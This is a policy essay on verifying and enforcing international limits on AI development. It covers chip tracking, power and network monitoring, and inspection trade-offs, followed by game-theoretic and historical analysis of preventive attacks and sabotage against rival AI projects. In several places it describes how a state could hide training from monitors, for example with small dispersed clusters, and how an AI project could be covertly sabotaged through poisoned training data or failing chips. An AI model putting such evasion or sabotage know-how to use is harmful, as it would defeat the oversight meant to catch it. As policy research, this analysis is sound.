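There is a good defensive reason for this order. Security researchers commonly tell the maker of a faulty product before they tell the public, so that the maker can repair it before criminals exploit it. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two cryptographic attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks did not affect any system in use.

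A Chinese official has more reason to worry. America's NSA, which also spies on foreign governments, knew for months about weaknesses unknown to the owners of the affected systems. There is no public evidence that the NSA used them, but if it had, the companies' silence would have looked the same to Chinese officials. In this case a rival could know the companies, the buildings and even the models' names, and still be unable to tell whether the work was for defence or attack.

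The companies may not keep their lead for long. Two of them made the discoveries independently, which suggests that a capable laboratory elsewhere could make them too. Every such laboratory also learns from the announcement that there is something to find. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

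Partial disclosure also caused some confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of rumours and apparently conflicting warnings in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. If American experts could not work out what their own government knew, foreign governments presumably found it even harder.

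VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and has mostly not disclosed why. Anybody who judges American AI by the models on sale will therefore underestimate it, and a cautious rival will try to correct for this by guessing. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as they were about Khrushchev's missiles.

### What would give a secret AI programme away

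Different AI programmes leave different traces, and the ones that need the most equipment are the hardest to hide.

| Secret programme | What a rival can easily see | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that no longer wait for approval | The drones, but not their software | Trials, or their behaviour in combat |
| Military work in a civilian data centre | The building and its power supply | Staff, or compute spent on work that makes little commercial sense |
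| A very large training run at an undeclared site | Possibly the construction work | Suppliers, missing chips, power use and staff |
| A dangerous capability found by accident | Nothing unusual | Staff, theft, or a sudden change in what the company publishes |

Chips are the best clue to a large training project because few companies can make the most advanced ones. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes tracking chips from the factory and checking how their owners use them. It argues that this would make large projects hard to hide. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion because it is defending its own proposal against critics, but the physical argument is sound for large sites, because a state that puts many chips in one place also has to build a large power supply and cooling system.

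Smaller sites are harder to detect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them, and could combine several such clusters for one training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that, from the outside, a small cluster's power use looks much like that of a large hospital or a cold store. Splitting the work between sites tends to make training slower and more awkward, but a government that wanted secrecy badly enough might accept the delay.

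Inspectors can learn more from power use at a site they already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that training leaves a regular rhythm in a data centre's power use, which is expensive to disguise from a meter outside the operator's control. The meter cannot show whether the finished model will have civilian or military uses.

Insiders can reveal a programme's purpose when its equipment does not, and they were important in all three historical cases. The owner of Junkers exposed the German programme, Pasechnik exposed the Soviet one, and a defector helped the inspectors in Iraq. AI researchers also change employers and talk to friends at rival companies, and a state would find it hard to stop this overnight. But a secret AI project would need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, most of whose workers built and ran factories. If AI systems do more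 of the research, even fewer people will need to know the project's purpose. Insiders may also come forward too late. Pasechnik defected 17 years after his government signed the treaty, but a secret AI programme that started with a finished model and a working data centre might need to stay hidden for only a few months.

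## How cheating could be detected, and what inspection costs

Governments would depend less on spies and defectors if their rivals let inspectors in. Rivals seldom do, even when they have little cheating to hide, because inspections that show compliance can also expose weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

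In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to stop it. An agreement works only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, and do not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose a 60% chance of detection within a year is enough to deter cheating. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, the two states can agree on any level from 60 to 75%. If it can safely allow only enough for a 40% chance, no level of access meets both conditions, and both states go on arming even though an agreement would leave them better off.

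Inspections must be more likely to detect cheating when a state has more to gain from it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none. A ban on superintelligence would need very close inspection, at least between governments that expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage. But Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying.

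Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. It planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it mainly feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Limits on battleships avoided this dispute because navies could check compliance by spying. These rivalries and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting security is probably a common obstacle. Governments that do not want a limit can also use it as an excuse.

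### Where inspection gives too much away

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies by how widely armed forces and businesses use them and whether outsiders can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is also widely used, that access reveals a great deal about what else those armed forces and businesses are doing.

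| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Yes, silos look unlike space launch sites | Narrowly | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Production of uranium and plutonium | No, the same plants can supply reactors or bombs | Narrowly | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes, by their guns and armour | Widely | Limits without inspectors |
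| Drones since 2006 | Often not | Widely | No limits |

States accept nuclear inspections partly because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons went worse. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that they would never use the shuttle that way. The Reagan administration later considered inspections an unacceptable risk because satellites by then served so many military and commercial purposes.

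Most military AI has the same two problems as drones, though training the largest models is a partial exception. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the chips used for training between missile silos and biological laboratories. A large training site is hard to hide, but its chips may do civilian and military work side by side. An inspector checking one training run could learn which sites do secret work and how fast the country can mobilise its compute.

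### The odds of getting away with it

Suppose inspectors and spies together have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. The programme then has a 70% chance of staying secret in any one year, and a government that needs three years has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of keeping it secret throughout.

A shorter breakout time improves the cheat's odds considerably.

| Time needed | Chance of escape if the yearly chance of discovery is 30% | Yearly chance needed to catch nine cheats in ten |
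|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 99% |
| 1 year | 70% | 90% |
| 3 years | 34% | 54% |
| 10 years | 3% | 21% |

Other states also need time to respond. If they need a year, they have to discover the three-year programme within its first two years, and they will fail to do so 49% of the time. They could never respond in time to a programme that took only six months. Daley makes a similar point about AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, other states learn what happened, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

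This arithmetic assumes that each year brings a fresh chance of discovery, which is too optimistic, because a programme that is well hidden this year will probably be well hidden next year. Suppose half of all secret programmes have a 60% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are so well disguised that they have no chance of discovery. The average in the first year is still 30%, but 53% of programmes would now go undiscovered for three years. The Soviet biological weapons programme was probably of the well-disguised kind. If it had faced a 30% chance of exposure every year, its chance of concealing its scale for 17 years would have been about one in 430.

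Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, which can also ruin an agreement. Suppose a detection system assesses 1,000 cases, and the state is cheating in 100 of them. If the system catches 30% of the cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of the honest states, it raises 30 real alarms and 45 false ones, so only 40% of its alarms are real. A more sensitive system that caught 60% of the cheats but accused 20% of the honest states would do worse, with only 25% of its alarms being real. If that system ran once a year, an honest state would have a 49% chance of at least one false accusation within three years.

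A second check can make accusations much more reliable. If inspectors followed up the original 75 alarms, confirmed every real violation and cleared nine out of ten of the honest states, about 87% of the remaining accusations would be correct. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares this approach to disease testing, in which a cheap test of pooled samples shows which people need a more precise one. But the follow-up usually requires inspectors to enter the site, and an honest state may have good reasons to refuse.

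### Ways of checking a data centre

If the United States and China agreed to cap the compute used to train any one model, they could check compliance in several ways, but none would be enough alone.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | How much compute a state has, and where | Smuggled chips and military stockpiles | Practical for new chips if governments cooperate |
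| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites that nobody declared | Small sites, and the work inside large ones | In use |
| Power monitoring | Whether a known site is training a model | The model's purpose | Research stage |
| Records of data traffic | Whether the work broke a rule | Work on hidden chips or cables | Needs development and testing |
| On-site inspection | The equipment and how it is connected | Undeclared sites | Routine in nuclear treaties, untried in AI ones |
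| Interviews and whistleblowers | What a project is for | Anything that staff do not know or will not tell | Quick to start, but unreliable |

Under the kind of chip tracking MIRI proposes, inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and later confirm that it was in a declared data centre. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Manufacturers could also build new chips to report their location and to stop working if somebody disabled the reporting. Military data centres are harder to check, because a government might refuse to open them even if they contained nothing forbidden. Its rival would then have to guess how many chips were inside.

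Traffic records are the most ambitious method, because they are meant to reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else. In the scheme that Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a device on the data centre's network first turns the passing data into short codes that do not reveal the contents. The operator cannot later change the data behind a code without others noticing.

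The operator then sends the actual data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes. A program that both sides have examined then checks whether the work broke a rule, and reports only the result. Inspectors still have to visit the original data centre to check that no cable bypasses the device, and sensors have to monitor the equipment after the inspectors leave.

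Some leading chips already have security features that could produce similar codes. Adding new features would take years and probably require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. It would also create a new suspicion, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Network devices can use simpler chips that both governments can examine. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could build and install such devices within months, although a complete system would take a few years. The neutral data centre may be the hardest part to accept, because each government would have to send some of its most valuable secrets to a building that its rival helped to design.

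Visits and interviews are less novel. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at random with 24 hours' notice, and much of their work consists of counting and measuring. Inspectors in a data centre could count chips and trace cables. Barnett also suggests regular interviews with AI researchers. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project. But insiders often come forward for reasons inspectors can't plan for. Much of what Iraq had hidden after the 1991 war was revealed only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

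### Software inside a permitted machine

These methods would be much less useful for autonomous weapons. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules on data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. For AI weapons, they expect the same effort to raise verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

A limit on training restricts an activity that needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but a ban on autonomous weapons might restrict only one function of a drone whose camera, motor and processor are all legal. To prove that the function was missing, an army would have to show inspectors the drone's software. The software could reveal how the drone copes with jamming, or which shapes it recognises as a tank, and an enemy could use that to design better camouflage.

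Drones also move and operate from military bases, so inspectors could not watch them continuously as they might watch a data centre. Investigators could examine a weapon's records after an attack to see whether a person had chosen the target. That would require armies to keep honest records, but the experts in Geneva removed the reference to traceability from their text in September 2026.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

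In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections offered opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley concludes that governments make a political choice about how much doubt to accept, since no instrument could have shown whether three inspections or seven were enough.

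He also argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in power or network data may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of compute. The inspected state has to consider what future AI could extract from the data its rival stores today, so it hands over less. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then point to the gaps and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

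Suppose hourly power readings give inspectors a 50% chance of catching a violation. Better software raises this to 65%, but the software can also use the readings to predict when a new model will be ready. If the inspected state will then share only monthly averages, the chance might fall to 40%, lower than before the software improved.

Daley does not claim that this always happens. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a new method helps if it catches more cheating without exposing the inspected state any further. Daley therefore wants systems that let the inspected state check exactly what inspectors collected and kept, but he considers it conjecture that they could withstand a hostile government.

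He suggests that the two countries might begin by declaring large training runs in advance, without limiting them. This would give each side some warning of what the other was doing, but it would appeal mainly to governments that expect any lead to be temporary. A government that believed it was about to gain a lasting advantage would have little reason to announce it.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

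Baker reviews the inspection systems of treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. Some of these systems have run for decades. In each area, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on the material that governments declared. It seems to have done this well, since no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under full IAEA safeguards in about 50 years. But it repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including Iraq's. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty. None acquired a weapon as a member, although North Korea left and built one several years later.

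The discoveries in Iraq persuaded governments to strengthen the system. States that accept an additional protocol have to declare more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. This stronger system has no known major failure, but violations may have gone undiscovered, and Iran is the only state known to have tested it. Inspectors detected secret nuclear activities there but could not establish the details because Iran did not fully cooperate. The IAEA also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites.

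Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI hardware would be no harder than the nuclear inspections states have already managed. He recommends starting with a limited inspection system, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

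The nuclear comparison is weakest on speed. A programmer can change AI software in an afternoon, but Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests. AI software also lacks the physical signs that help expose a nuclear weapons programme. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and fairly rare, and a new missile needs test flights that radar can track.

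### A limit that algorithms wear away

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Critics think a skilled designer would need less, but the amount will not fall each year. A limit on training compute, by contrast, has to keep falling, because better algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance. In image recognition, the compute needed once halved every nine months, and the limit may have to fall faster than that.

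Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips today. Researchers could train an equally capable model in the same time with 5,000 chips after about two years and nine months at the slowest of those rates, or about nine months at the fastest. A state could probably hide a cluster of that size. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including ones that do ordinary commercial work.

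In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published figures in December that make the problem look more urgent. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), and some of these were among the most capable models of their time. Anthropic had earlier called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

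*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models used more. Still, a limit that covers only the largest models would miss some that a rival has good reason to fear.

Developers could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan objects that further training can greatly improve a model without changing this measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his examples, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but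 scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models and outside auditors who work inside the company. These would reveal more about what a model can do, but they would bring outsiders closer to the developer's secrets. If compute becomes a poorer guide to danger, inspection between rival states will have to become more intrusive, which will worsen the trade-off between transparency and security.

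### Is the window closing?

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI even if they later decide they must. Some obstacles are reversible, since a government that refuses inspections today could accept them after a frightening accident. But nobody can make researchers forget an efficient training method, and chips would be very hard to collect once they had spread to thousands of small owners.

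Inspection would change most once somebody trained a model that was dangerous in itself or could automate AI research. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. The biggest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Inspectors would have to monitor small clusters of chips everywhere, and limits on human researchers would have little effect if the model could carry on their work.

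MIRI supports a halt, which gives it an interest in persuading governments to act soon. Governments still have time to act, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and chip production remains highly concentrated. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, even though they assume that developers will be able to split training between distant sites and that algorithms will improve rapidly.

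However, their timetable starts only when governments make a serious effort. At the rates Barnett cites, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of at least 27. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, which makes his warning hard to test. The first steps he recommends, such as tracking existing chips and developing monitoring devices, are fairly cheap and do not commit a government to stopping AI development.

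Even a system that caught every violation would deter nobody if governments were unwilling to act on what it found. Barnett thinks governments might have to use military force in extreme cases.

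## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government that launches a preventive attack acts because of what its rival might be able to do in a few years, even if the rival has kept every promise it made. As the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, such an attacker has no broken rule to point to, unlike a government that uses force to uphold an agreement.

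In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power stations as possible targets of such an attack, along with the people who work in AI or fund it. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, assassins or saboteurs instead of bombers.

### Why a rising rival's promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that bargaining can fail when the balance of power is shifting, because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break the agreement. This is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that his result holds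 even if the two states know everything about each other. For example, the strongest boy in a class may believe a faster-growing classmate who promises never to bully him, but next year nothing will make the classmate keep his word.

Suppose two states must divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period would get all of it in both. The declining state would win with probability p₁ if it fought now, and with a smaller probability p₂ if it waited. If we ignore the damage a war does, fighting now is worth 2p₁ to that state on average.

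If it keeps the peace, the rival can give it at most everything today, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival will offer only p₂, because that is all the declining state could then expect from a war. The declining state therefore attacks if 2p₁ is greater than 1 + p₂, which is the same as:

p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p₁

The left side is how far its chance of winning will fall. It could already get a share of p₁ by threatening war today, so the right side is the most that the rival can still add to that share.

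| Chance of winning now, and later | Value of attacking now | Most it can get from peace | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, falling to 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 50%, falling to 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | No |
| 90%, falling to 60% | 1.8 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 40%, falling to 10% | 0.8 | 1.1 | No |

When the chance falls from 70% to 20%, the rival could prevent the war by giving up more than 0.4 in the second period, and it would probably like to promise that. But once that period came, it would have no reason to give up more than 0.2.

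The result also depends on how long the new balance of power lasts. If the second period is twice as long as the first, a state whose chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% can expect 1.5 from attacking and at most 1.4 from peace, so it attacks after all. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage is especially dangerous because such an advantage would, by definition, last.

Suppose that the declining state loses c whenever war takes place. A small c does not change its incentive to attack, because it reduces the value of fighting now and what the rival must offer later by the same amount. But the rival's later offer cannot fall below zero, so a state that receives everything today gets at least 1 from peace. If its chance of winning is falling from 70% to 20%, attacking is worth 1.4 − c, and any c above 0.4 removes the incentive. The loss from nuclear war would be far larger. If it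 were 20 on this scale, any chance above 2% that the attack led to nuclear war would be enough to remove the incentive.

This assumes that a government that keeps the peace will, at worst, lose whatever is in dispute. If a government instead expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it, and so values the second period at −10 rather than 0, it will attack unless the risk of nuclear war is above 52%.

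### Who would attack, and when

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines the same problem without a formal calculation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025): the kind of power shift a state expects, how well a preventive strategy would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will come quickly and last.

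Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

The two-period model suggests one reason for the difference. In it, a state attacks if its chance of winning would otherwise fall from 90% to 60%, but not if it would fall from 40% to 10%, although both drops are 30 points. The stronger state could already get nearly everything by threatening war, so its rival has little left to offer. A state with AGI would also know that the technology worked, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to guess whether it would work.

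Mueller gives further reasons why China might not attack an American project that was ahead. Its leaders could let the Americans do the expensive research, then copy it and try to use it better. An attack would destroy the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go.

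Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise leaders. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become may prepare for it better, but they may also become more willing to attack.

RAND has looked at this in crisis exercises on its Infinite Potential platform. It ran 52 two-hour exercises based on nine scenarios in about a year, according to RAND's Rich Girven. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. The players, who advise an American president, first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

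Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or counter China's, while players more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

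The exercises show that people given the same intelligence can recommend opposite policies because they disagree about what AGI is. A rival trying to predict Washington's response would have to know which view would prevail. However, two hours of role play cannot show what a president would do with millions of lives at stake, and the players made decisions only for the American side.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

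Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of preventive attack could keep states from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project. A state that expects them to do so has little to gain by trying to build superintelligence, so no state makes a serious bid for dominance.

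An attacker could escalate in steps, starting by spying on a developer's staff and messages. It could then sabotage the work covertly, for example by bribing an employee to tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so engineers might blame a bug. If sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, then bomb the buildings, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

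Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because spying and sabotage are fairly easy and defence is hard. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it.

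Hendrycks and colleagues add that states would have to work to keep such a standoff stable. Each side should know which actions the other would respond to, and how, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend that states build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable. States would also need some form of inspection to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. In their view, the standoff is a way to gain time for such arrangements.

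### Targets, thresholds and intelligence

Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections and added an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that an attacker needs to stop only one training run, and that cyberattacks might be enough. But a developer could repair the damage and resume training from a saved copy, so the attacker might have to keep finding new ways into the developer's systems for years.

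It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Researchers will probably reach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which would be an obvious trigger. Waiting for clear evidence is risky, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block the attack. A state that relies on sabotage therefore has to act early, when its evidence is weakest. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with something close to paranoia.

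A state might never have good evidence about a rival's AI programme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects China to follow American projects closely because American security is too weak to prevent it. It also gives the counterargument that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see everything and still not be alarmed. Kaplan's figures on training compute make the problem harder, since the size of a data centre has become a poorer guide to what its owner can build.

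Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers. The RAND reply had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and they respond that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They consider the aggressor to be the state that seeks total power over the others. This moral argument is reasonable if the rival is seeking total power, but it does not help a government find out whether that is true.

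MAIM does not convincingly describe the present. Companies openly pursue superintelligence, and Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a long contest over how well each country uses AI. Both governments' views could change after a sudden breakthrough.

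Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and the commitment problem is milder if power shifts slowly. Suppose the two states divide something over six equal periods, and one of them now has a 70% chance of winning a war. That state attacks if its chance will fall by 10 points each period, but not if it will fall by 5, because the rival can then compensate it for each loss as it happens.

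His alternative includes formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity.

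Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires data centres to stay vulnerable, so that each state can stop the other's project. That vulnerability also tempts each state to attack. If data centres were well protected, neither state would have much to gain from attacking, but neither could stop a rival project that was about to go badly wrong. People who fear war more than runaway AI will prefer protection. During the transition, however, a rival could take new fortifications as a sign that a bid for dominance was about to begin.

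### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The case for attacking is strongest if superintelligence would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, because AI could find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate mobile missile launchers or create a missile defence that works. They don't explain how anyone would build such systems.

Fearon argues the opposite in his chapter for Perry World House. To cancel a nuclear deterrent, AI would have to enable either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed practically every weapon. Such a strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% for each weapon, there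 is still an 18% chance that at least one survives.

The chances might not be independent, since a single flaw in a command network could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect such networks from outside ones, and that disabling communications would give the attacker only a limited time to destroy the weapons themselves. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that AI can undermine some encryption. But Fearon also suggests using random codes printed on paper, which no amount of computing can break if nobody steals or reuses them.

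The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by using decoys or choosing a missile's path at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai. Even perfect missile defence would not stop other methods of delivery. Fearon notes that drug smugglers regularly defeat border controls, and asks why a government could not do the same with small nuclear devices. Worries about American missile defence seem to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

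Even a small nuclear arsenal can give a state a lot of protection. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares wars between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. With nuclear weapons, such wars are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more may win. War over Taiwan would therefore remain possible, but a lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

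Fearon's argument depends on defenders having time to adapt. Moving submarines or replacing a command network can take years, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time. He accepts that even modest improvements in first-strike weapons could lead to more arms racing and greater fear in a crisis. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

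Fearon has the better argument about nuclear states that prepare in time. His argument weakens the case for preventive attack because a state would have less to fear from a rival's AGI and more to fear from attacking a nuclear power. But leaders who have not heard the argument, or do not believe it, may still attack. Mueller stresses that beliefs about AGI matter more here than the truth about it.

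### What past attacks achieved

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes several times. Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known and most disputed example. Iranian aircraft had bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage. The Israeli attack destroyed the reactor, and with it Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack nevertheless made an Iraqi bomb more likely. Before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build one, without a firm decision or an organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb when that war began, but only the war stopped the programme.

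The Israeli attack on Syria in September 2007 was more successful. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the desert with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have built another. Syria had depended heavily on foreign help and a single facility, so it would have struggled to start again. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site.

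Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is closer to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, where security researchers discovered it. Iran replaced the destroyed centrifuges and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

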